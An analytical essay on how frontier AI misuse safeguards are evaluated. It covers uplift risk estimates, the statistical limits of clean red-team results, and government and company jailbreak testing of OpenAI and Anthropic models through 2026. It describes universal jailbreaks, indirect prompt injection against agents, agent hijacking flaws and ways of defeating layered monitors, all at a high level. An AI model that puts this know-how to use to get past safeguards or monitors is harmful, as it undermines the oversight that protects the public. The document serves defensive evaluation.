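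The figure of 0.13 is based on the assumption that would-be attackers are spread evenly over the year and don't change their plans when the jailbreak appears. Clymer and colleagues make a similar assumption in their simulation. But real attackers might wait for a jailbreak. If 25 of the year's 100 attackers saved their requests for the week the jailbreak worked and got all the answers they needed, they alone would add 0.5 successes. The total would be about 0.6, well above the ceiling, even though the developer had reacted just as quickly. The calculation could also overstate the risk, because an attacker who needs help for months gains little from one week of access.

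### The inputs nobody can measure well

Red-teaming gives a developer reasonable evidence about only one part of this calculation, the effort needed to get past the safeguards. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) accepts that current methods can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but says more research is needed to relate this difficulty to overall risk.

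Nobody knows how many people would attempt a biological attack with an AI model's help, and researchers would not find out by running a survey. The share who would persist is just as uncertain. It depends on the motives and patience of people researchers can't observe, so the example's drop from 95% giving up to 20% giving up is a guess about psychology.

The 2 percentage points are also hard to establish. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears and rarely measure what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools such as web search. UK AISI's studies of people working with and without a model give better evidence, but for the most serious harms such studies have to stop well before the end of the task.

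Expected harm is hard to estimate even for cybercrime, which happens constantly. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate it using the number of attacks, the chance that one succeeds and the damage it does. They started from an estimate of $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime damage, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central estimate. The total could be several times too high or too low even before AI is considered.

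A complex attack succeeds only if every stage works, so Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each stage. This makes the overall estimate sensitive to small errors. With five stages, a 60% chance at each gives about 8% overall, while a 70% chance at each gives about 17%. An expert could easily be off by ten points at every stage, which would change the overall estimate by about a factor of two.

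Their evidence was weakest on how release conditions change the harm, such as whether a developer opens a model to the public or only to vetted users. A safeguard assessment has to answer much the same question. The authors describe all their values for attack volumes, success rates and release conditions as their own illustrative assumptions. For biology, they found the evidence too limited to support any numerical threshold.

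### What a clean test can show

Suppose a developer reports that testers made 1,500 attempts to break its safeguards and every one failed. If the attempts were independent and each had the same chance p of success, the probability of 1,500 failures in a row is (1 − p)^1500. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/1,500, or 0.2%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate per attempt is no higher than 0.2%.

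At a rate of 0.2%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 further attempts is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't distinguish a system that nobody can break from one that will probably fail within the next 1,000 attempts. To bring that 86% down to 5%, the developer would need about 58,000 test attempts without a success.

Measured rates are often well above 0.2%. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI testing company Gray Swan, lists the chance that a jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In reports from November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. These figures don't show how hard it is to find a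 universal jailbreak, because one success may unlock only a single answer.

The assumption of independence also favors the developer. Testers often try many variations of one idea, and if the first fails, the others probably will too. If the 1,500 attempts consisted of 30 ideas with 50 near-identical variations each, they would provide little more evidence than 30 independent attempts. The upper bound would then be nearly 10% per new idea instead of 0.2% per attempt.

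Attackers learn from each refusal and change their approach, so their attempts don't come from the same pool as testers'. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic raised a related concern in a paper published on 13 November 2026. The company argued that single-prompt tests and refusal counts may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops. A developer could run 1,500 single questions without a failure and still learn very little about how the model behaves on the fifteenth turn of a long conversation.

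Once someone publishes a jailbreak, the success rate for anyone who copies it can jump from tiny to close to 100% within a day, so the 1,500 earlier failures don't predict what happens next.

### Breaking a safeguard and proving it robust

Testers can disprove the claim that a model has no universal jailbreak by finding one, but they can't prove it however many attempts fail, because the next tester may think of something new. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risk doesn't mean the risk is low, particularly if the red team had limited access or resources. It adds that the result can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they run and what tools the model can use.

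*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that to rule out misuse by testing, evaluators would have to be better than every potential attacker at finding every route to harm. That is difficult for a team with a few weeks, but it may be possible if the developer limits its claim to a particular kind of attacker. A group of specialists with inside knowledge might well be better than any amateur with $30,000, which is the comparison Clymer and colleagues need. The same can't be assumed for a criminal organisation or a state.

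Developers can also test safeguards under harsher conditions than real use. Shah and colleagues point out that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer's staff. They propose to compensate by giving the red team full knowledge of the safeguards or by loosening the safeguards for the test. If skilled testers still fail with these advantages, that is better evidence that the safeguards work than if testers with only ordinary accounts fail. But it is hard to say how much extra effort by an attacker such an advantage replaces.

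In July 2025, researchers were still studying how to measure safeguards' resistance to new kinds of attack, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). The forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, therefore declined to recommend an ideal combination of safeguards.

A report that a model "held" should state the test conditions. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that two of four leading models had held under identical conditions. This helps compare the four, but the result may not apply to an attacker with more time or a different method. Evidence from how long UK AISI's testers take to find jailbreaks is limited in the same way.

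A successful attack is stronger evidence, but what it disproves depends on the developer's claim. Any jailbreak refutes a claim that the safeguards can't be broken, but a narrow one that took months to find may be consistent with a claim only that residual risk is below a ceiling. The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a scale for making such distinctions in cybersecurity. It scores a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how broadly it works, and how easy it is to use and to find, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The draft is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the forum advises against relying on it yet.

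### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to the uplift model is that it makes guesses look like measurements. A company could report 0.13 added attacks a year without knowing whether there are 10 would-be attackers or 1,000, and changing that input alone moves the result from 0.013 to 1.3. A company that wants to release its model also has an incentive to choose the lower number.

Clymer and colleagues concede much of this. They call theirs a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution where a conclusion depends on its details. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, because a company that releases a language model has to make some judgement about these quantities anyway. If the company writes its estimates down, critics can point out which ones are wrong.

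They also suggest choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution leads to "crying wolf". If a company multiplies four inputs together and doubles each one to be safe, its estimate becomes 16 times as high, and the company may hold back a model that was well within the ceiling.

The defence works better for some uses of the model than for others. In the invented example, a fix after 30 days leads to about 1.7 times as many added attacks as a fix after 7 days. This ratio is the same with 10 would-be attackers or 1,000, so it can help a company decide how much to invest in faster patching. A release decision, however, requires comparing the model's estimate with a fixed ceiling. That comparison depends on every uncertain input, so the estimate's second decimal place is meaningless there.

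Another worry is that developers evaluate their own safeguards. In the example safety case, the company picks the experts, approves the list of harmful requests, hires the testers and sets the threshold. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) notes that the results of red-teaming depend heavily on who does it, and discusses the charge that red-teaming is "security theater", a way to show the public that someone is dealing with the problem.

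Clymer and colleagues respond with rules about incentives. Testers should own no shares in the company and should earn a bonus for raising the estimated risk. The company drops contractors who do much worse than the others, and a public bounty programme pays outsiders only when they succeed. These rules deal well with testers who are lazy or loyal to the company, but they do less about the experts, whose judgement supports most of the numbers, or about managers who dislike the result.

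Outside review would help more, which is why UK AISI included it in the five steps. But Business Standard found in November 2026 that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critic's comparison of companies' biology safeguards, argues that OpenAI and especially Anthropic have given decent evidence of robustness, but not a full and valid safety case. The companies are not entirely to blame, since AISI has acknowledged that it doesn't yet know the best way to write safety cases for frontier AI.

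Some outside testers have set rules to protect their independence. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks from AI, has published reports on unreleased models independently of their developers and plans to keep doing so when necessary and helpful. It also asks developers for versions without safety filters, though they can decline to give it access.

Even an honest test can go out of date if the developer changes the safeguards afterwards. SecureBio tries to test a version as close as possible to the one the public will get. This reduces the problem at launch, but the company in the example updates its safeguards every day, so within a week its users have a system that nobody has tested in exactly that form.

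Most of those updates should make the system safer, and Clymer and colleagues answer the objection with continuous testing, which updates the estimate as the safeguards change. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* likewise recommends that developers report how they reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge. Continuous testing handles gradual change well, provided that the developer keeps funding it after attention to the launch fades.

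This answer is weaker if the developer loosens the safeguards, perhaps because a classifier blocks too many paying customers. The example safety case bases its claim that the safeguards will stay in place on the company's own policies and on the observation that no outsider seems likely to be both willing and able to remove them. But the company could remove them, and an outsider who had read the safety case at launch would have no way of knowing if it did.

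## Government tests of safeguards up to 2025

Few outsiders can check a developer's safety case, but a government evaluator with special access can attack the safeguards that the case depends on. The safeguards chapter of the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of such attacks. Leading developers have since replaced most of the models it describes, so the 2026 cases are better evidence about current safeguards. The earlier tests show how fast safeguards had improved by the time of the report and how developers responded when a government evaluator got past them.

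### A universal jailbreak for every system

AISI's testers try to get answers that violate the developer's policies, and they found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. These jailbreaks worked across a range of malicious requests, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Universal jailbreaks became harder to find. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a public attack on the first system, and it worked 98% of the time. The second system took an expert more than seven hours and required a new attack, which worked 89% of the time. AISI links such progress to the extra layers of safeguards that several companies added and to their greater effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

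The UK government described the change from 10 minutes to seven hours as "a roughly 40-fold improvement". The two figures measure different kinds of work, since the 10 minutes exclude the time somebody had already spent inventing the public attack on the first system. The improvement is still real, because most attackers would start with whatever is public.

Xander Davies, who works on these tests at AISI, used the same figures in a talk and called expert time a "pretty rough metric". Davies (2025) says in *State of Jailbreaks* that the testers develop more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders make progress. The team that spent seven hours on the second system was therefore probably better than the one that broke the first, so the figures may also understate how much the safeguards improved.

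AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts. It also warns that the success rates measure how often a model complied, not whether the information was correct or a novice could use it.

### Uneven protection

Progress varied by system and by request. The UK AI Security Institute published four comparisons of the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak. The time for the better-defended developer in the second row comes from Davies.

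| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems, released six months apart, biological requests | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Two recent systems from different developers, biological requests | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| The same system, other harmful requests and biological requests | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

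The result in the second row weakens the government's claim the most, because a person who wants help with a biological weapon can choose the weaker of the two systems, whose safeguards failed in half an hour. AISI attributes such differences mostly to how much a company has invested in its safeguards and to which of its systems get the strongest ones.

The gap between types of request has a similar cause. A company may add a monitoring model that detects only biological misuse, which leaves other requests much less protected. Biological weapons work also has fewer legitimate uses than many other dangerous subjects, so a developer can block it with little loss of usefulness. AISI also found that protection was uneven within single categories of misuse, and that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

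Davies thinks this explains why outsiders find the subject confusing. A company can truthfully report that its model resists biological misuse while people on Twitter truthfully report, soon after launch, that they got it to produce something toxic.

AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. Building a model with a given ability gets cheaper over time, so eventually someone will offer a model with that ability and no safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay this and give governments and companies an "adaptation buffer", or time to prepare. Safeguards that experts can break in seven hours may therefore still be worth having. The buffer may be short, though, since AISI estimated that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones.

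### The competition with 1.8 million attempts

AISI found little sign that greater capability alone makes models better at resisting attacks. Across the models it compared, differences in general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attack (R² = 0.097). The attacks came from a public competition that AISI sponsored with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others.

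*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper by Gray Swan and AISI, describes a competition with $171,800 in prizes for getting AI agents to break their rules. Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts. The agents ran on 22 models from eight companies, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking. The British and American institutes coordinated the judging. Automated systems gave the first verdict, and human experts were available for appeals.

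More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Every model broke its rules repeatedly on every type of behaviour tested. The success rate per session, in which a participant could try several times, was 12.7%. It was 27.1% when the attacker hid instructions in material the agent read, such as a web page, and 5.7% when the attacker typed them into the chat.

The researchers then reran a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models, including some that weren't in the original test. A single attempt elicited 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts elicited nearly 100% for most models. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too. A low success rate among people searching for an attack is therefore weak evidence of how safe a model is once they have found one.

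The competition tested something different from AISI's seven-hour attack. In a typical failure, an agent disclosed another patient's medical records, and none of the reported categories covered biological weapons specifically. Some prizes also rewarded the number of successes, which gave participants a reason to reuse whatever had worked before, so the 3.4% figure is not the chance that a new idea works.

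The organisers of a later competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), shared all of its data with two government evaluators, UK AISI and CAISI.

### UK AISI and OpenAI

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and use software on a user's behalf. OpenAI treated the model as having High capability in biology, although the company had no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI did the same in August for the reasoning version of GPT-5. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both models therefore needed safeguards that would "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

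OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent to refuse dangerous biology requests and added two automated systems. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checked them for dangerous content. The agent by itself responded safely 88% of the time on one set of difficult prompts. The reasoning model caught 84% of the content it should have flagged on another set.

If the two layers failed independently and at the same rates on the same requests, only about 2% of difficult requests would get past both. But an attacker would look for requests that defeat both layers at once, so the real figure could be much higher, and measuring it requires attacking the whole system.

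UK AISI began doing so in May 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute had access that no criminal would have:

- prototypes of the safeguards and helpful-only versions of the models
- OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the monitoring models
- the ability to have some safeguards switched off, including account bans

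The two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained its classifiers. The end-to-end tests were especially useful because they exposed faults in the product's configuration that let harmful content in or out without triggering the moderation system. Testing the classifiers alone would probably have missed these faults.

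The trade publication VentureBeat reported that red teams found seven universal exploits in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI deployed fixes before launch. This is good evidence that the launch version was better protected than earlier prototypes. Readers can infer little from it about how long that version would withstand a new attack, because each fix changed the system the testers had measured.

According to OpenAI, AISI believes the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end of the most intensive period, testers needed sophisticated techniques to develop a universal attack on the full moderation system, and they set off many warnings while doing so. OpenAI concludes that monitoring would probably catch a real attacker at this stage and that a ban would eventually follow.

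That argument is reasonable, and Clymer and colleagues used it too when they added time to a tester's score for each ban. But AISI tested with bans disabled, so the test showed that warnings appeared but not how soon OpenAI's staff would have acted on them. An attacker who spread the work over several accounts might also have lasted longer. OpenAI says it had measures against this but doesn't report that AISI tested them.

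OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent sufficiently minimised the risk. It based this finding on an internal report, and OpenAI has published a summary of that report. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's assessment, *Risky Business*, praised the company's precaution and transparency but left open whether the framework could prevent misuse.

### CAISI and the hijacked agent

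CAISI, the American team, looked at another danger in ChatGPT Agent, that an attacker might take over an agent while an innocent person was using it. Refusal training against biological misuse does not prevent this. CAISI had early access to the product and attacked the released version in July 2025.

CAISI found two previously unknown flaws. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. CAISI first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after more work it found a way past those protections that succeeded about half the time.

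OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. If CAISI had stopped at its first assessment, it would have reported the two flaws as harmless, and the product would have remained open to an attack that worked half the time.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had established whether the model needed them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had this capability, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

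The most important addition was Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which read both requests and answers in real time. At first they covered only biological weapons. When Anthropic activated them, it said it did not aim to stop narrow jailbreaks or to withhold single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic supplemented the classifiers with slower monitoring systems, rewards of up to $26,000 for people who reported a universal jailbreak, and contractors who watched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

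Anthropic's policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interpreted this as a duty to identify the most likely routes to a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. The company set no numerical limit on risk because it saw no solid statistics to base one on, whereas Clymer and colleagues built their whole example around such a limit. Anthropic's interpretation is easier to satisfy, since a significant obstacle can still leave a good deal of risk. The company acknowledged that stricter interpretations were possible.

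It did make one numerical prediction. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on 10% to 20% of days, or fewer. The upper end is 73 days a year. In the previous section's invented example, a jailbreak that worked all year raised the added attacks from 0.1 to 1.6 a year. One that worked on 10% to 20% of days would raise them to between 0.25 and 0.40, above the example's ceiling of 0.2.

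Anthropic had two reasons to be less worried. It expected an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that worked for a day or two would be of limited use. It also found that jailbreaks often made the answers worse.

Anthropic's best evidence of how much effort a jailbreak takes came from a public challenge that used earlier classifiers and eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. They needed 50 hours on average, and none needed less than an estimated 33. After getting seven answers, they still needed at least three more hours to get the last one, so these "universal" jailbreaks had to be adapted to each question. Anthropic cautions that the classifiers it deployed were smaller than those in the challenge and set to block fewer harmless requests, which could make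 them easier to beat.

A small trial supported the claim that jailbreaks can worsen a model's answers. Anthropic divided 24 people with a scientific education but no experience in biology into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. The group with an unguarded model did significantly better than the group with only internet search, but the group that used a working jailbreak on the safeguarded model did not, despite having an extra day. With groups this small, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbroken model, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would give the same result.

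AISI's results are a reason to take that warning seriously, because the universal jailbreaks it found hardly reduced a model's accuracy. Safeguards that depend on jailbreaks making the model less accurate may work against most amateurs, but only until an expert shares a jailbreak that avoids this problem.

For this reason, Anthropic also relied on repairing its classifiers quickly. In one experiment, it generated variations of known jailbreaks and retrained a classifier on them. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. A new classifier took less than an hour to make and up to two hours to evaluate, but deploying it could take days. The repair also increased the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocked on one set of advanced biology questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%.

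### Government attacks on Anthropic's classifiers

The public version of Anthropic's safeguards report mentions tests by external partners but does not name a government body. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published in September 2025, reports that both bodies tested several versions of the company's classifiers on models such as Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment and continued testing afterwards.

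The testers could test safeguards before they went live and attack versions of the models with protection ranging from none to full. Anthropic also gave them details of its design, lists of known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores as they attacked. A tester who can watch the score change learns much faster than an attacker who sees only a refusal, so times measured under these conditions would be a poor guide to how long an ordinary attacker would need. Anthropic gives no times for the government tests.

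The institutes found a range of vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic patched directly. The company restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak because it judged that a patch would leave related attacks possible. No other government finding from 2025 is known to have changed a developer's safeguards as much.

The testers also built a system that improved attacks automatically and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to strengthen its safeguards in September, when Opus 4 and 4.1 were already publicly available. Anthropic later announced a new version of the classifiers and conceded in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences.

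### Repairs without reported delays

In their public accounts of this work, OpenAI, Anthropic, UK AISI and CAISI don't mention any launch that a company delayed or cancelled because of a government finding. Some delays may have gone undisclosed, since a company that spends three extra days on a fix has little reason to announce it.

The way the companies organised the work made a refusal unlikely anyway. OpenAI describes its work with UK AISI as continuous improvement of the safeguards, not tied to an individual launch. Neither company has said that its model had to reach a particular score in the government's tests. When an institute reported a jailbreak, the company's engineers could repair it, and the company itself decided when the repairs were good enough.

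Most of what is public about these repairs also comes from the companies, which both published their accounts on 12 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is a short statement that refers to those two posts for details. The source for UK AISI's favourable view of OpenAI's safeguards is OpenAI's post. The Trends Report doesn't name the systems in its timed comparisons, so readers can't tell whether the system that lasted seven hours was one of those the companies described.

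Davies gave some confirmation from the government side, saying that his team had worked with both companies and in each case had found attacks, reported them and helped to fix them. The companies also disclosed failures they could have kept quiet about, such as the need to redesign a safeguard. But neither said how many of the government's working attacks remained unfixed on release day, which would have been the most informative figure for users about the launches.

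In 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI nevertheless released the model.

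## GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, released after evaluators broke their safeguards

OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 with what it called its strongest safeguards to date. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says that before the launch, experts at UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards in six hours. The jailbreak also worked on requests that the model handled as an agent over many turns.

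Eleven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public. By then UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing the new model's cyber safeguards, and it expected to find more.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 23 April | UK AISI jailbreaks GPT-5.5; OpenAI updates the safeguards; UK AISI can't verify the final version |
| 23 April | OpenAI launches GPT-5.5 |
| 3 June | Private red teams get access to GPT-5.6 |
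| 24 June | OpenAI's chief executive tells staff that the US government wants a limited release |
| 26 June | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### The version UK AISI couldn't check

After UK AISI reported the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times. The version it then gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the testers couldn't establish whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI launched the model anyway. The company gives no dates for the attack, the updates or the attempted check, and it doesn't explain why it didn't wait.

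A short delay would probably have been enough to test the updates. The first jailbreak took six hours. As calculated earlier, about 24 hours of expert work without another jailbreak would have been good evidence that the updates did more than block one attack. A few testers could do that work in a day or two once they had a working version.

OpenAI had other evidence about the launch version, which blocked every serious jailbreak that outside red teams had found and verified in separate campaigns against the cyber safeguards. But this shows only that the safeguards withstood known attacks, the least demanding of the four meanings of "sufficient". OpenAI also doesn't report whether it retried UK AISI's jailbreak on the launch version, which its staff could have done without the institute.

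The jailbreak gave access to a capable model. In separate capability tests by UK AISI, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The institute concluded that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it had a way in. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, found that the model significantly helped novice and moderately skilled attackers find and exploit software flaws.

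The American unit, CAISI, also tested GPT-5.5 before launch, but the CAISI results that OpenAI published cover only capabilities. UK AISI's six-hour figure is therefore the only published government measurement of how well this model's safeguards resisted attack.

The result doesn't extend to biology. Expert red teams could get past GPT-5.5's refusal training on biological weapons with sustained effort, but OpenAI reports that its classifier detected the most important of those jailbreaks and that the launch version blocked all the serious ones the testers had verified. UK AISI didn't run those tests, so they aren't a fair comparison with its six-hour attack. The difference is still plausible, because UK AISI's earlier tests found a similar gap between biology and other subjects.

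### Why OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient

OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High but not Critical in cyber capability, so its framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its Safety Advisory Group decided that the safeguards met this standard, based on an internal report that OpenAI has published in shortened form. OpenAI aimed to slow attackers down while helping defenders. It relied on layered safeguards like those of ChatGPT Agent: refusal training, a monitoring system with a fast classifier and a slower reasoning model, and account reviews that can lead to a ban. People who needed the riskier abilities for defence could apply to a vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

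OpenAI uses the same monitoring system for several of these layers, so they don't work independently. The system keeps users outside the vetting programme from getting help with large-scale searches for software flaws, and it supplies warnings that lead to account reviews. A jailbreak that gets an answer past the monitor can therefore also get past the limit for unvetted users, and it may leave the account reviewers with fewer warnings to act on.

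The account reviews would still have some value, because someone developing a jailbreak usually fails many times first, and each failure can raise a warning. OpenAI also says it uses a variety of signals to assess an account. But it doesn't report how quickly its staff would have stopped an attacker using UK AISI's method, which matters most if the monitor has already failed.

OpenAI also argued that the danger was limited. It had GPT-5.5 work for days on attacking well-defended software such as browsers, and the model found promising flaws but never produced a complete working attack. This result supports OpenAI's view that the model was below the Critical threshold, but it is much less reassuring about small companies with poor security, the kind of target that UK AISI thought the model might be able to attack.

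### A preview at Washington's request

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, of which Sol is the most capable. The Information first reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff on 24 June that the federal government had asked for a staggered release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the request came from two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology. Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

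Two days later OpenAI gave a few partners access to the models, after sharing their names with the government. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that there were 20 partners. Altman had told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "customer by customer".

OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and a June executive order had set up only a voluntary scheme for early government access. But a company may find it hard to refuse such a request. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had advised OpenAI not to launch without approval from several agencies. Earlier that month, according to Fortune (2026), his department had used export controls to force Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models.

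In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted the preview as the fastest way to a general release but objected to making such arrangements the default, arguing that they keep good tools from users and defenders. Altman said that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters report in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

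Critics of the companies also objected to the process. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety, told CNN it was "ad hoc, personalised, opaque, possibly lawless", as reported in The News International's *White House restricts OpenAI's GPT 5.6 model release plans*. He thought the government was entitled to recall dangerous models, but only by a fair and transparent procedure.

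### Capability or safeguards?

The public evidence suggests that the request was about what GPT-5.6 could do rather than a failed safeguard test, but officials gave no detailed reason. Axios' source mentioned only "security concerns", and Quartz reported that the government wanted to test the security of new models before their wider release, which could mean testing their capabilities or their safeguards.

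Most accounts attributed the limited release to the model's capabilities. Fortune cited "capability concerns", and The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* described a worry about what a sufficiently capable model could do. The News International reported that the White House thought GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with powerful cyber abilities. OpenAI also cited the jump in capability, and doubts about how much benchmarks reveal, when explaining its phased release. None of these accounts mentions a jailbreak by UK AISI.

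But capability alone doesn't explain the request well. OpenAI had updated another model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on 22 June. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) described it as rivalling Mythos in cybersecurity, yet the release met little political resistance. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi judged that Sol still fell short of Mythos.

Officials haven't given their reasons, but one possible explanation is that OpenAI promoted GPT-5.5-Cyber to security companies and researchers but planned to offer GPT-5.6 to everyone. If that was the reason, the government had an interest in the safeguards even though nobody said so, because a model's dangerous abilities matter most when the public can reach them.

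Safeguards may have played a larger part in ending the preview. DW, citing Axios, reports that the White House cleared the public launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes Altman as saying the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. Neither he nor the White House is known to have published a list of those changes.

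The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from 9 July, lists among its main points that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The corresponding list in the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), from 26 June, doesn't include this point. OpenAI may have tightened the safeguards during the preview, or it may have measured their effect only later.

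The company also broadened its claim about the safeguards, calling them sufficient "for the preview period" in June and for general availability in July. The June claim was much easier to defend, since a jailbreak does little damage if the only users are 20 partners known to the government. From 9 July the same safeguards, or somewhat stricter ones, had to prevent misuse by anyone who opened an account.

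### Jailbreaks in every round

UK AISI and OpenAI put GPT-5.6's safeguards through several rounds of attack and repair, as they had with ChatGPT Agent. The testers again had inside access, and they could immediately see how the classifiers labelled each attempt.

In every round the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks as an agent, including finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. The jailbroken model also appeared to do as well as usual on public tests of offensive cyber skill.

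This undermines one of OpenAI's reasons for confidence. OpenAI worries less about narrow jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. OpenAI argues that if the attacker needed a new jailbreak for each exchange, the model would perform worse and the cost would rise exponentially.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes 50 steps and the attacker gets each step past the safeguards 90% of the time. If one block ends the attempt, only about one attempt in 200 succeeds. If the attacker can retry a blocked step, however, 50 steps take about 56 tries. The effort required grows exponentially with the number of steps only if a block has lasting consequences, such as a ban. The argument also covers only narrow jailbreaks, so it doesn't apply to the kind UK AISI found, where one method works across many requests and the model stays just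 as capable.

OpenAI had itself spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks with automated red-teaming, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for 80 years. It tested the best attack it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability. The jailbroken model solved 10.0% with the safeguards on, and none after OpenAI strengthened them.

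The automated search found an attack that worked and let OpenAI stop it, but UK AISI's experts kept finding universal jailbreaks. OpenAI doesn't publish a CyberGym score for those jailbreaks with the safeguards on, so the two sets of attacks can't be ranked precisely.

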